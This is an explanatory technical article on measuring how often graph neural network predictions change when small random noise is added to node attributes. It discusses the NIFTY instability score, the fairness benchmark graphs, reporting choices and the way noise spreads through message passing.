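# Robustness of graph neural network predictions to small random noise in node attributes

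## Graph neural networks, node attributes and random noise

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about the members of a network, using their measured properties and those of the members connected to them. The members are the nodes of a graph and the connections are its edges. Each node has a vector of attributes, which for a bank client could be numbers representing age, loan amount and gender. The most common task is node classification, in which the model assigns each node one of a fixed set of labels. *Node Classification with Graph Neural Networks* (Salama, 2021) gives a standard example in which the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations, the attributes record which words a paper contains, and the label is the paper's subject.

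Training and prediction usually take place on the same graph. The model has every node, edge and attribute from the start, but the labels of only some nodes, and must predict the rest. Because the nodes are connected, an error in one client's record can change the prediction for another client.

Real node attributes contain errors, such as mistyped ages and rounded or outdated incomes. *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik, 2021) measures how slight changes in attributes affect predictions. Its instability score is the percentage of test nodes whose predicted label changes when random noise is added to the attributes. The paper uses this score to evaluate NIFTY, a training method meant to make graph neural networks both fairer and more stable.

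### Message passing, encoder and classifier

Most graph neural networks work by message passing. Each node begins with its attribute vector, and in every layer of the network it combines its current vector with those of its neighbours. Agarwal and colleagues write the update in this general form:

new h_u = σ(W_a h_u + W_n Σ h_v)

Here h_u is the current vector of node u, and the sum runs over u's neighbours v. W_a and W_n are weight matrices learned in training; W_a applies to the node's own vector and W_n to its neighbours' vectors. The function σ acts on each entry separately; a common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose every node has a single attribute, node u has the value 1, its two neighbours have 2 and 3, and the weights are W_a = 0.5 and W_n = 0.1. The new value of u is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 1.0. If the second neighbour's value rises from 3 to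 4, the new value of u becomes 1.1, even though u's own attribute has not changed.

The well-known architectures differ mainly in how they combine neighbours' vectors. A graph convolutional network (GCN) takes a weighted sum of the node's own vector and its neighbours' vectors, with smaller weights when the nodes have more neighbours, and multiplies the result by one shared matrix. The most common version of GraphSAGE averages the neighbours' vectors, then multiplies the average and the node's own vector by separate matrices. A graph isomorphism network (GIN) sums the neighbours' vectors, adds the node's own vector times an adjustable factor, and passes the total through a small ordinary neural network.

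After one layer, a node's vector depends on its immediate neighbours, and each further layer extends this reach by one step. The NIFTY experiments used a single layer with 16 output numbers per node, so noise could affect a node's vector only through its own attributes and those of its immediate neighbours.

The encoder consists of the layers that turn attributes and edges into a vector for each node, called the node's representation. A separate classifier turns that representation into a label. In the NIFTY experiments, the classifier was one further layer ending in a sigmoid, a function that converts any score into a probability between 0 and 1. Noise can move a representation a long way without changing the label if the node was far from the classifier's dividing line, but a tiny movement may change the label of a node close to the line.

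### Lengths and stretching factors

The Euclidean norm is the usual measure of how far noise moves an attribute vector. It is the square root of the sum of a vector's squared entries, so the vector (3, 4) has norm 5. Normal noise with standard deviation s on each of d attributes typically has a norm of about s√d, which is about 0.52 for 27 attributes and s = 0.1.

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) sends the vector (1, 1), of length 1.41, to (3, 9), of length 9.49, a stretch of about 6.71. It sends (1, −1), which has the same length, to (3, −1), of length 3.16, a stretch of about 2.24. These are the largest and smallest stretch factors for this matrix, so its spectral norm is about 6.71. A bound built on spectral norms tends to be pessimistic about random noise because the noise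 seldom points exactly in the direction of greatest stretch.

### The three NIFTY graphs

Agarwal and colleagues built three graphs for their experiments from tables with one row per person. Later work on fair graph learning has used these graphs heavily.

| | German credit | Recidivism | Credit defaulter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 1,000 bank clients | 18,876 defendants | 30,000 card holders |
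| Attributes per node | 27 | 18 | 13 |
| Edges | 22,242 | 321,308 | 1,436,858 |
| Average number of neighbours | 44 | 34 | 96 |
| Similarity needed for an edge | 80% of maximum | 60% of maximum | 70% of maximum |
| Label | good or bad credit risk | bail or no bail | default or no default |
| Sensitive attribute | gender | race | age (25 or under, over 25) |

The NIFTY paper connects two rows with an edge when their similarity reaches the threshold in the table, so none of these edges records a friendship, a payment or any other contact between two people. The paper bases similarity on the Minkowski distance, a family of distances that includes ordinary straight-line distance. The natural formula would be 1/(1 + distance), which gives identical rows a score of 1. The printed formula has a minimum in place of the distance, which is probably a misprint.

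The edges repeat information that the attributes already contain, so they may not help. *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compared a GCN with a multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network that ignores edges. On German credit the two were about equally accurate (71.5% for the GCN, 71.4% for the perceptron). The perceptron was more accurate than the GCN on the other two graphs, Recidivism (88.1% to 84.5%) and Credit defaulter (76.9% to 73.6%). A graph network on this data therefore takes in noise from dozens of neighbours and gains little or no accuracy, which makes these graphs an odd choice for studying the stability of message passing in particular.

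The datasets also circulate in different versions. For each graph, Qian and colleagues list fewer edges than the NIFTY paper, and the difference is exactly half the number of nodes, which suggests that the original counts include a connection from each node to itself. *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) differs more, listing 200,526 edges for Credit defaulter. If that figure counts each edge once, the average card holder in this version has about 13 neighbours instead of 96. Scores from two papers on the same dataset are comparable only if both papers used the same edge file.

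When researchers compute an instability score, they add noise to the attributes but leave the edges unchanged. This is easy to defend for a citation graph, since a wrong word count does not alter who cited whom. It is more artificial for the NIFTY graphs, because recomputing the similarities after adding noise would add or remove edges between pairs of clients near the threshold, and the score omits this effect. *Training Robust Graph Neural Networks by Modeling Noise Dependencies* argues more generally that noise in attributes can spread to the edges and even to the labels, so it is unrealistic to assume that the noise is independent of both.

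### Other disturbances that go by similar names

"Robustness" and "stability" have several meanings in this literature, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Much of the work on robustness concerns adversarial attacks, in which someone searches for the most damaging change within a fixed budget. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, describes attacks that flip the prediction for a chosen node by editing very few edges and attributes around it. Random noise is a much milder test. For a score that is a weighted sum of d attributes, the worst possible change of a given length moves the score about √d times as far as a typical random change of the same length, or about five times as far for the 27 attributes of German credit. A label that survives a thousand random draws may still flip under one well-chosen change, so a low instability score is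 not evidence of security against an attacker. Whether that matters depends on the setting. The survey points out that real adversaries may lack the freedom to rewrite edges that many attacks assume, and typing and rounding errors occur without an adversary.

Changes to edges raise different problems because an edge is either present or absent. It cannot be changed slightly, as an age can be shifted by a hundredth of a standard deviation. In the update above, one new edge adds a neighbour's whole vector to the sum. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports experiments on edge changes, with up to 30% random new edges in one set of tests and deliberate attacks on the edges in another. Most defences likewise address the structure of the graph. According to *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a thesis on robustness and generalisation, research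 has made only limited progress against attacks on attributes.

Random noise in node attributes can also be large. *How do Probabilistic Graphical Models and Graph Neural Networks Look at Network Data?* (2025) tests the effect of shuffling the values within a node's attribute vector, so that they end up under the wrong attributes, for none, half or all of the nodes. Graph attention networks (GATs), which learn how much weight to give each neighbour, appeared more sensitive to the shuffling than simpler autoencoder models, perhaps because corrupted attributes distort the learned weights. Shuffling is a reasonable imitation of missing or worthless data, but it provides little evidence about whether predictions are robust to noise as small as a rounding error.

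The term "prediction instability" can also refer to predictions that change when the data do not. In *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022) trained 50 copies each of GCN and GAT on each of seven standard graphs, varying only the random starting weights, and counted how often two copies of the same model gave a node different labels. Accuracy varied little between copies, with a standard deviation of at most 1.4 percentage points, but two copies disagreed on between 1.6% and 10.5% of the nodes for GCN and between 3.6% and 10.3% for GAT.

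Those averages combine low disagreement on nodes that a model classifies correctly with much higher disagreement on nodes that it misclassifies. For GCN on Computers, a graph of Amazon products, a second copy gave a different label to about 5% of the nodes that the first had classified correctly and to 33% of those it had misclassified. Disagreement generally rose with the error rate but stayed far below the maximum that the error rates allowed. Two copies that each misclassify 31% of the nodes, as GCN did on the citation graph CiteSeer, could disagree on up to 62% of all nodes, but they disagreed on only 7.3%. Klabunde and Lemmerich also found less disagreement for wider networks and for nodes in central positions, and more for deeper networks and for higher rates of dropout, the random switching-off of units during training.

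Retraining disagreement measures how much predictions change when the model is retrained and the input stays the same. The instability score measures how much they change when noise is added to the input of one trained model. Nodes near the classifier's decision boundary are presumably prone to both kinds of change, but neither number can replace the other. Another trained copy with the same accuracy may have a different instability score, which is a good reason to average over several runs, as the NIFTY paper does with five.

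### Why NIFTY joined stability to fairness

Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision about a person not depend on a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. For an encoder, Agarwal and colleagues take this to mean that a node's representation must stay exactly the same when one flips only the sensitive attribute. Stability concerns how the representation changes when the other attributes shift a little. Both properties depend on how the encoder responds to changes in a node's input, so a method that weakens this response ought to help with both.

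They make the connection precise through Lipschitz continuity, which requires the output to move at most a fixed multiple of the distance the input moves. If the sensitive attribute takes the values 0 and 1, flipping it moves the input by a distance of 1, so their noise bound also applies to the flip, with 1 in place of the length of the noise. Chen and colleagues, in *Stable Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint*, later used a Lipschitz bound to stabilise another family of fairness methods.

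Counterfactual fairness and stability under random noise are only loosely linked. Counterfactual fairness requires a node's representation to stay exactly the same when the sensitive attribute is flipped, so no classifier built on that representation can change its label. A Lipschitz bound only limits how far the representation moves, and even a small move may flip the label of a node near the decision boundary. In practice, a model can also have one property without the other. For example, an encoder could ignore gender completely but be highly sensitive to loan amount. In the NIFTY experiments, an unmodified GCN on German credit changed 21.4% of its predictions when gender was flipped and 11.8% under random noise, while GraphSAGE on Recidivism changed 6.4% when race was flipped and 41.2% under noise.

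The flip is also a narrow test of fairness because it leaves every other attribute unchanged. In a fuller causal account, changing a person's race would also change whatever else in the record depends on it. *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports that connected nodes in these graphs tend to share the sensitive attribute, so message passing can make bias worse. A model could therefore pass the flip test for a defendant's own race and still infer it from the defendants connected to them.

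## How the share of changed predictions is measured

An instability score comes from two runs of the same trained network, one on clean attributes and one on noisy ones. The steps are:

1. Train the network as usual, then fix its weights and switch off dropout.
2. Run it on the original attributes and record the predicted label of every test node.
3. Draw a random number for every attribute of every node and add these numbers to the attributes. Leave the edges as they are.
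4. Run the network again with the same weights and record the new labels.
5. Count the flips, meaning the test nodes whose two labels differ, and divide by the number of test nodes.

The score does not depend on the true labels, so a bank could compute it for new clients whose loans have not yet ended.

The two runs must differ only in the noise. If dropout stays on, some predicted labels can change even when the input does not. Encoders that are random by design cause the same problem. For example, the encoder in GRAFair, a fairness method proposed in *Debiasing Graph Representation Learning based on Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024), computes a mean and a spread for each node, then draws the node's representation at random from the corresponding normal distribution. Two runs of such a model can give different predictions unless both use the mean or the same random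 draws. The setup can be checked by running the whole procedure with the noise set to zero, where the share of changed predictions must be 0.

### The formula

Let X be the table of node attributes, N a table of random numbers of the same shape, and n the number of test nodes. Write ŷ_v(X) for the label that the network predicts for node v from the attributes X. Then

flip_v(N) = 1 if ŷ_v(X + N) ≠ ŷ_v(X), and 0 otherwise

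and the instability score for one draw of the noise is

S(N) = 100 × (1/n) × Σ flip_v(N)

where the sum runs over the test nodes. With R separate draws N_1, …, N_R, the average score is

S̄ = (1/R) × (S(N_1) + … + S(N_R))

The prediction for each node v has a probability q_v of changing under a random draw of noise. The score from a single draw varies around 100 times the average of q_v over the test nodes, and the mean score S̄ approaches that value as the number of draws R grows.

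The average share of changed predictions does not show how the changes are distributed across nodes. Suppose that 50 of 250 test nodes lie almost on the classifier's decision boundary and their predictions change in half of the noise draws, while the other 200 predictions never change. The expected share is 10%, the same as if each of the 250 predictions changed in a tenth of the draws. If the nodes were a bank's clients, the bank could send the 50 doubtful ones to a human reviewer in the first case and rely on the remaining predictions, but in the second case there would be no such group to review. Distinguishing the two cases requires recording how often each node's prediction changes over many draws, which takes no extra computation once the draws have been run.

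### How much noise, and in what units

The standard deviation of the noise, s, affects the share of changed predictions more than any other choice. For example, a client's score might be a weighted sum of the attributes, with a weight vector of length 1, and lie 0.2 above the dividing line. Adding independent normal noise with standard deviation s to each attribute changes the score by a normally distributed amount with the same standard deviation. The label therefore flips with probability Φ(−0.2/s), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below x. This probability is 2% for s = 0.1, 16% for s = 0.2 and 42% for s = 1.

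The probability in this example stays below 50% however large s becomes, because the noise is as likely to push the score away from the line as towards it. Real networks are not exactly linear and can exceed 50%, but the limit helps in interpreting published figures. In a two-class model with an instability score in the forties, the noise has almost drowned out whatever the attributes contributed.

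A value of s is hard to interpret without knowing the units of the attributes. Suppose a loan attribute runs from 0 to 20,000 with a standard deviation of 2,500. If the researcher rescales every attribute to the range 0 to 1, noise with s = 0.1 corresponds to an error of about 2,000 in the loan. If the researcher divides each attribute by its standard deviation, the same s corresponds to an error of 250. Without rescaling, it corresponds to an error of a tenth of one currency unit, which is too small to affect any model's predictions, but the same noise would shift a yes-or-no attribute by a tenth of its range.

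Agarwal and colleagues do not state the standard deviation of the noise behind their instability scores. They do describe the noise used in training, which changes each attribute with probability 0.1, but the evaluation noise may not be generated the same way. At the same standard deviation s, noise that changes a tenth of the attributes has on average about a third of the length of noise that changes all of them (√0.1 ≈ 0.32).

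The code repository that Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021) published with the paper gives some reason to distinguish the two. Its command for training and scoring NIFTY sets the probability to 0.1, but its command for scoring a plain GCN does not set it. Both commands run nifty_sota_gnn.py. Anyone comparing a new model with the published scores should use the noise scale from that script, along with any rescaling of the attributes, which may differ between datasets.

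Reporting a curve over several noise levels avoids the choice of a single s. In *GraphMinNet*, Ahamed, Cheng and colleagues (2025) raise the noise level from 0% to 30% in steps of five points. They test both white noise with the same spread for every attribute and noise proportional to the average magnitude of the features. Proportional noise removes much of the dependence on units, but a yes-or-no attribute that is almost always "no" receives hardly any noise because the attribute's average magnitude is close to zero.

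The number of attributes also affects the total size of the noise. A citation graph might describe each paper by 1,400 possible words, of which a typical paper contains 18. Coded as ones and zeros, such a paper has an attribute vector of length √18, or about 4.2. Noise with s = 0.1 on all 1,400 entries has a length of about 3.7, nearly as long as the attribute vector, even though the change to each entry is small.

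### Which attributes receive noise

Normally distributed noise suits measured quantities such as income but works badly for yes-or-no attributes, because no client has a value of 1.07 for "owns a telephone". Categories have the same problem. A loan's purpose is usually stored as several columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others, and noise can turn these into values such as 0.94 for "car" and 0.08 for "furniture". The network still computes a label for such a record, but the result is little evidence of how it would handle errors that a clerk could make.

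A more realistic method would flip each yes-or-no entry with some small probability, occasionally replace one category with another, and keep normally distributed noise for the continuous attributes. The researcher would then have to choose an error rate for each kind of attribute, and the link to Lipschitz bounds would be lost because flipping an entry changes it by a fixed amount. Leaving the discrete attributes unchanged is simpler and preserves the link, but the score then covers only some of the attributes, possibly a small share of them.

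Evaluators also have to decide whether to add noise to the sensitive attribute. Zhang and colleagues do not. If noise is added to it, the instability score partly measures the same thing as the counterfactual flip test, to a degree that depends on the noise scale s. With gender coded as 0 or 1, noise with s = 0.1 almost never moves a client's value halfway to the other one, but noise with s = 1 moves it by more than 1 about a third of the time. A model that relies heavily on gender would then look unstable, however it responds to noise in the other attributes.

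### Which nodes receive noise

The usual procedure adds noise to every node, which imitates a data source with small errors throughout. A lender may care more about what happens when one client's record is wrong and the rest are right. Measuring this requires adding noise to the target node alone, with a separate run for each test node, because noise on one target would otherwise reach the others.

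Zhang and colleagues describe their score as the percentage of label changes "in the perturbed test nodes", which may mean that they add noise to the test nodes but not to the training nodes.

The update rule from the previous section shows how much the three protocols can differ. In this example, each node has one attribute, and the rule gives a weight of 0.5 to the node's own value and 0.1 to each neighbour's value. The target node has 44 neighbours, the average on German credit. With s = 0.1, noise on the target alone typically moves the sum by 0.050. This rises to 0.060 if a quarter of the neighbours are also test nodes and receive noise, and to 0.083 if every node receives noise. These numbers depend on the weights and on whether the network sums or averages over neighbours, but the three protocols generally give different scores for the same model.

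### An example with 250 test nodes

The repository lists a "Robustness Score" of 0.1160 for a GCN on German credit with random seed 1. The score is the fraction of test nodes whose predictions changed, in this case 11.6%. This is consistent with 29 changed predictions among 250 test nodes, a quarter of the 1,000 clients.

Other figures also support a test set of 250 nodes. Every flip-based score the repository lists for German credit is a multiple of 1/250. In the paper, the smallest nonzero average for this graph is 0.08%, with a standard deviation of 0.18 over five runs. Both values result if one of 250 predicted labels changes in one run and none change in the other four.

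A count of 29 out of 250 leaves considerable uncertainty about the underlying flip rate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express it. For an observed proportion p among n cases, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If 11.6% of 250 predictions change, the 95% Wilson interval for that share runs from 8.2% to 16.2%. A competing model that scores 9% on the same graph would therefore not be clearly more stable. The repository lists a score of 0 for NIFTY on German credit, but this does not prove that the model's predictions never change, because the interval for 0 changes in 250 predictions extends to 1.5%.

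The Wilson formula assumes that each node flips independently of the others. This is false on a graph when every node receives noise, because the noise on one client enters the sums of all its neighbours. Suppose two test clients have 44 neighbours each and share 30 of them. If the network averages over neighbours, the noise in the two averages has a correlation of 30/44, or 0.68. Two clients who both lie just above the dividing line will then tend to flip in the same draws.

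Even weak dependence can matter, because a test set contains so many pairs of nodes. If the average correlation between the flips of two test nodes were just 0.02, the variance of the score would be about six times as large as the formula assumes (1 + 249 × 0.02 = 5.98). The 250 nodes would carry as much information as 42 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 5% to 25%. The correlation can also be negative. When shared noise pushes scores upwards, clients just below the line flip and those just above it do not, and a downward push does the reverse, so the total count varies less than the formula assumes. The interval of 8% to 16% is therefore only a guide.

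A forward pass through a small network takes a fraction of a second, so S(N) should be measured over more than one noise draw. Its spread over, say, 200 draws shows how much the score depends on the noise, including the effect of dependence between nodes. To compare two models, one should add the same 200 noise tables to the input of both, so that luck in the draws affects both scores alike.

Increasing the number of draws does not remove the uncertainty that comes from training. For the GCN on German credit, the five runs of Agarwal and colleagues had a standard deviation of 1.87 percentage points. Independent flips among 250 nodes would alone produce about 2.0 points, so this spread gives no sign of large differences between the trained models. On Credit defaulter, GraphSAGE averaged 38.19% with a standard deviation of 14.97 points. If a quarter of the 30,000 card holders were test nodes,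 independent flips would account for only about 0.6 points, so nearly all of the spread must come from something else, most likely differences between the trained models. A very narrow interval from one trained model on a large graph can therefore overstate the precision of the estimate.

The repository and the paper also differ on one result for RobustGCN, a defence against adversarial attacks that serves as a baseline. On German credit, the repository lists a score of 13.2% with seed 5, while the paper gives an average of 4.48% and a standard deviation of 1.07. Five runs that average 4.48% and include a value of 13.2% must have a standard deviation of more than 4, so the repository's run either was not one of the five or used different settings.

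### Accuracy under noise

A more common way to test robustness is to measure accuracy at increasing levels of noise. Ahamed and colleagues do this for GraphMinNet, a network for tasks that depend on distant parts of a graph. On two molecule datasets, where the model labels whole graphs instead of single nodes, they report that performance stays consistent up to the highest noise level. This does not show that the individual predictions stay the same.

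Suppose a model classifies 100 test clients as good or bad risks, and the noise has the following effect.

| | Correct after noise | Wrong after noise |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before noise | 70 | 10 |
| Wrong before noise | 10 | 10 |

Accuracy is 80% both before and after the noise, but 20 clients receive a different decision, which gives an instability score of 20%.

With two classes, every flip turns either a correct label into a wrong one or a wrong label into a correct one. If a share a of the nodes goes from correct to wrong and a share b from wrong to correct, the instability score is a + b and the change in accuracy is |a − b|. The change in accuracy can never exceed the instability score, and it can be zero even when the score is large. If accuracy is 80% both before and after the noise, up to 40% of the labels could have flipped. With three or more classes, a label can also flip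 from one wrong class to another, which does not change accuracy.

Measures based on ranking can also miss flips. On one of the two molecule datasets, Ahamed and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If noise raised every score by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same because the order would not change, but every case just below the classification threshold would flip.

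The better measure depends on the purpose. A bank that cares about total losses can accept 20 changed decisions if ten improve and ten get worse, but a client whose application is rejected because of a rounding error has reason to care that the decision changed at all.

Zhang and colleagues define GRAFair's robustness score as the percentage of labels that change, citing NIFTY, but their formula is for the change in accuracy, |a − b|, the absolute difference between the probability of a correct prediction on clean attributes and on noisy ones. The formula is probably a mistake. For a plain GCN on Recidivism, they report 21.98%, almost identical to the 21.97% in the NIFTY paper, which would be a strange coincidence if they had measured something else.

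The scores agree less well elsewhere. For a plain GCN on Credit defaulter, Zhang and colleagues report 22.66%, four times the 5.63% that Agarwal and colleagues found. For NIFTY with a GCN on Recidivism, Zhang and colleagues report 6.99% and Agarwal and colleagues 13.28%. Differences in the noise, the edge file or the training settings could each explain these gaps. Readers cannot tell which, because both papers describe their noise only as random or normal and don't give its scale.

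With one draw in each of five runs on 250 test nodes, the average share of changed predictions must be a multiple of 0.08%. On German credit, the scores of all seven methods compared with GRAFair are such multiples. GRAFair's score of 0.68% is not, so it must come from a different number of runs, draws or test nodes.

### Flips under a search for damaging noise

The same count of changed labels appears in work on adversarial robustness. Karn, Knechtel and Sinanoglu (2026), in *Black-Box Robustness Probing of Graph Neural Networks for VLSI Circuit Netlists*, study networks that take an electronic circuit as a graph, with logic gates as nodes. The tasks include recognising the type of each gate and detecting hardware Trojans, which are malicious additions hidden in a circuit. The paper's perturbation-induced error rate (PIER) is the percentage of test samples whose prediction changes after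 a perturbation. Karn et al. point out that PIER counts changes rather than errors, so a prediction that changes from wrong to correct raises both PIER and accuracy.

The perturbations to node attributes are adversarial rather than random. For single nodes, the attack starts with a tiny normally distributed perturbation, then uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the attributes in the direction that does the most damage to the prediction and returns them to a ball of fixed radius whenever they leave it. With a radius of 5 and 40 steps, this changed 84% of the predictions in node-level Trojan detection and 30.68% in gate recognition. Random noise of the same magnitude would normally change far fewer predictions, so a PIER of 30% and an instability score of 30% indicate very different levels of robustness.

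Their results also show that this percentage depends strongly on the set-up. In node-level Trojan detection, PIER was 50.5% for a radius of 2. For a radius of 12, it was either 83% or 100%, depending on the step size of the search. When the model labelled whole circuits, PIER was 28.57%, which corresponds to 4 of the 14 test circuits (Wilson interval 12% to 55%).

### How far the output moves

One can measure how far the predicted probabilities move instead of counting changed labels, commonly with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If a model gives the classes probabilities p_1, p_2, … before the noise and r_1, r_2, … after it, the divergence is Σ p_i ln(p_i / r_i). It is zero when the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart.

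A client whose probability of being a good risk falls from 0.51 to 0.49 changes label, with a divergence of only 0.0008. A client whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.65 keeps the same label, although the divergence is 0.26, more than 300 times as large. Divergence is therefore a poor substitute for the instability score when the decision is yes or no. It is the more sensitive measure, however, because it captures changes in probability that leave the label the same, and it suits applications that use the probability itself, such as setting an interest rate.

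Karn and colleagues include a measure of this general kind, which they call noise stability. It rises as the output becomes less steady under random noise. On gate recognition it was 0.055 for their GCN and 0.279 for GraphSAINT, a network trained on sampled pieces of the graph. GraphSAINT's output moved about five times as much, but its PIER was only moderately higher, at 35.72% against 30.68%. GIN had a noise stability of 0.185, lower than GraphSAINT's, but the highest PIER of the five networks they compared (47.25%). Part of the mismatch may arise because noise stability uses random noise and PIER uses a search, but a model whose outputs move a lot can also keep most of its labels if the outputs start far enough from the decision boundary.

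### What "robustness score" refers to

The measure that Agarwal and colleagues call instability in their paper is called "Robustness Score" in their repository, and Zhang and colleagues adopted that name. A lower score is better in both places, although the name suggests the opposite. A robustness score of 0.0 for NIFTY means that no label changed, but a reader could easily mistake it for complete failure.

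Other authors use the same term for a quantity that should be high. AutoGL's *Graph Robustness*, the documentation of a software library for automated graph learning, describes a robustness score based on the KL divergence between predictions on clean and disturbed data, where a higher score means a smaller divergence. AutoGL's code randomly alters edges, not attributes, and averages the distance over several altered graphs. A table that listed this score and the one from the NIFTY repository under one heading would mix scores that run in opposite directions and measure different quantities under different disturbances. The name "instability score" or "flip rate" avoids this problem, as does an arrow or a note that lower is better.

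### What to report

A published instability score is reproducible only if the report states every choice that can change it. One or two sentences are enough to describe the procedure. For a study on German credit, they could be: "We standardised the continuous attributes, then added independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 to them at all 1,000 nodes, leaving gender, the other discrete attributes and the edges unchanged. We counted label changes among the 250 test nodes, with dropout off, and averaged over 200 draws for each of ten trained models." The report should also identify the edge file and the train–test split, and publish the random seeds or the code.

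Alongside the share of changed predictions, studies should report the spread over noise draws and the spread over trained models separately, because more draws reduce the uncertainty from the noise but not the uncertainty from training, which only more training runs can reduce. Giving the share at several noise levels lets readers find the level that matches the errors in their own data. Studies should also report accuracy on the clean and the noisy attributes, which shows how good the model was without noise and whether the changed predictions did harm.

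## How attribute noise travels through message passing

Message passing mixes each node's noise with that of its neighbours before the noise reaches the classifier. Depending on the weights, this mixing can amplify the noise several times or cancel most of it.

### One layer and independent noise

Consider a layer without an activation function, in which a node's new value is a weighted sum of old values, with weight c_v on node v. If a researcher adds independent noise with standard deviation s to every value, the noise in the weighted sum has standard deviation

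s × √(Σ c_v²)

because the variances of independent numbers add, and a weight c multiplies a variance by c². With several attributes per node, the layer first turns them into one number with a weight vector, and the length of that vector multiplies the result.

For a node with d neighbours, the common rules give:

- **Sum:** every weight is 1, so the noise is √d × s.
- **Average:** every weight is 1/d, so the noise is s/√d.
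- **GCN:** the weight on neighbour v is 1/√((d + 1)(d_v + 1)), where d_v is v's own number of neighbours, and the node's weight on itself is 1/(d + 1). If all nodes have the same number of neighbours, every weight is 1/(d + 1) and the noise is s/√(d + 1).

The average client in the German credit graph has 44 neighbours, so summing over neighbours multiplies the noise by 6.6, while averaging and GCN weighting both multiply it by 0.15.

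In *GNN-VPA*, Schneckenreiter, Freinschlag and colleagues (2024) derive the same factors for sums and averages to explain why values can explode in networks that sum. They assume that the messages reaching a node are independent, which they concede is too strong because a message can also depend on the receiving node. The assumption is safer for attribute noise in a first layer that only weights and adds, because the researcher draws the noise independently. Their rule divides the sum by √d, which would leave the noise at s.

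A graph attention network (GAT) averages the attributes of a node's neighbours using learned weights that add up to 1. If the d neighbours have independent noise with standard deviation s, the noise in the average has a standard deviation between s/√d, when all neighbours get equal weight, and s, when one neighbour gets all the weight. This range is approximate because the noise also changes the weights.

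The size of the noise matters only relative to the signal. In the following table, every node has 44 neighbours, and the node being considered and all its neighbours have a true value of 1.

| Layer | Noise, in multiples of s | Value 1 becomes | Noise relative to value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of neighbours | 6.63 | 44 | 0.15 |
| Average of neighbours | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
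| GCN | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| GIN (own value plus sum) | 6.71 | 45 | 0.15 |
| GraphSAGE (own value plus average, equal weights) | 1.01 | 2 | 0.51 |

The classifier can learn weights 44 times as small when neighbours are summed, so summing is not 44 times as fragile as averaging. This rescaling works less well when the number of neighbours varies, because no single factor suits both a client with 9 neighbours and one with 100.

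The table also assumes that neighbours have the same true value. If their true values were unrelated and centred on zero, averaging would shrink both the signal and the noise by a factor of √44, and the signal-to-noise ratio would be no better than without a graph.

### The path for a node's own attributes

GraphSAGE weights a node's own vector separately from those of its neighbours. With weight a on the node's own value and b on the average of its neighbours, the noise is

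s × √(a² + b²/d)

Adding neighbours reduces the variance from their noise but not the variance from the node's own noise. If the node and the average of its 44 neighbours have equal weight, the node's own noise accounts for 98% of the variance. In a GCN it accounts for only 1/45, because the node is averaged equally with its 44 neighbours.

GCN and GraphSAGE differ most clearly when a single record is wrong. If a clerk overstates one client's income by 1,000, a GCN raises the client's new value by about 22, while GraphSAGE with a weight of 1 on the client's own income raises it by the full 1,000. However, the client's own record can also contain correct information that the neighbours lack, so removing GraphSAGE's direct use of it can reduce accuracy.

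### A second layer

A second averaging layer reduces noise further only if it brings in new nodes. Suppose each layer averages a node with its neighbours, and 45 clients are all neighbours of one another and have no other neighbours. The first layer gives them all the same average and reduces the noise to 0.15s. The second layer averages 45 identical numbers, so the noise stays at 0.15s.

If no two neighbours of a client shared any other neighbour, two layers would reduce the noise to 0.03s. This would require 1,937 clients within two steps of each client, but German credit has only 1,000, so its neighbourhoods must overlap. They probably overlap heavily, because two clients who both resemble a third tend to resemble each other.

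Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, prove that repeated averaging on a graph of N nodes can never bring the noise variance below s²/N, because an average of N independent errors has the lowest variance when all are weighted equally. An activation function such as ReLU between the layers does not add noise, because it never enlarges the difference between two inputs.

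### Errors that neighbours share

Averaging cancels independent errors but not shared ones. Suppose one branch of a bank records income before tax and the others record it after tax. If a client's neighbours all come from the first branch, their average income is wrong by as much as each individual record is.

When every pair of neighbours has errors with correlation ρ, the noise in their average is

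s × √(1/d + (1 − 1/d)ρ)

Suppose the noise in each neighbour's attribute has standard deviation s. For 44 neighbours, a correlation of just 0.1 raises the noise in the average from 0.15s to 0.35s, and adding more neighbours cannot bring it below 0.32s. With a correlation of 1, averaging does not reduce the noise, and summing multiplies it by 44. *GemNet* (2021), which presents a network for molecules, includes such correlation terms in its formula for summed messages. These terms are not zero because every message passes through the same weight matrices, so the paper estimates the variance from data. The usual instability test draws independent noise for each node, so it does not measure the effect of shared errors.

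### Averaging as a low-pass filter

A more general description comes from signal processing. If two connected nodes have the values 5 and 3, they share a common part of 4 and differ from it by +1 and −1. When each node averages its value with its neighbour's, both end up at 4, so averaging keeps the common part and removes the difference.

One can split the values on a larger graph into patterns in the same way. Each pattern has a frequency λ between 0 and 2, which is low when neighbours have similar values and high when they differ. *Revisiting Graph Neural Networks* (NT and Maehara, 2019) shows that one averaging step multiplies a pattern by 1 − λ. A pattern with frequency 0.1 keeps 90% of its size after one step and 81% after two, while one with frequency 0.9 keeps 10% and then 1%. Independent noise is spread over all frequencies, so averaging removes much of it. An error shared by a whole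 neighbourhood has a low frequency, so averaging removes little of it.

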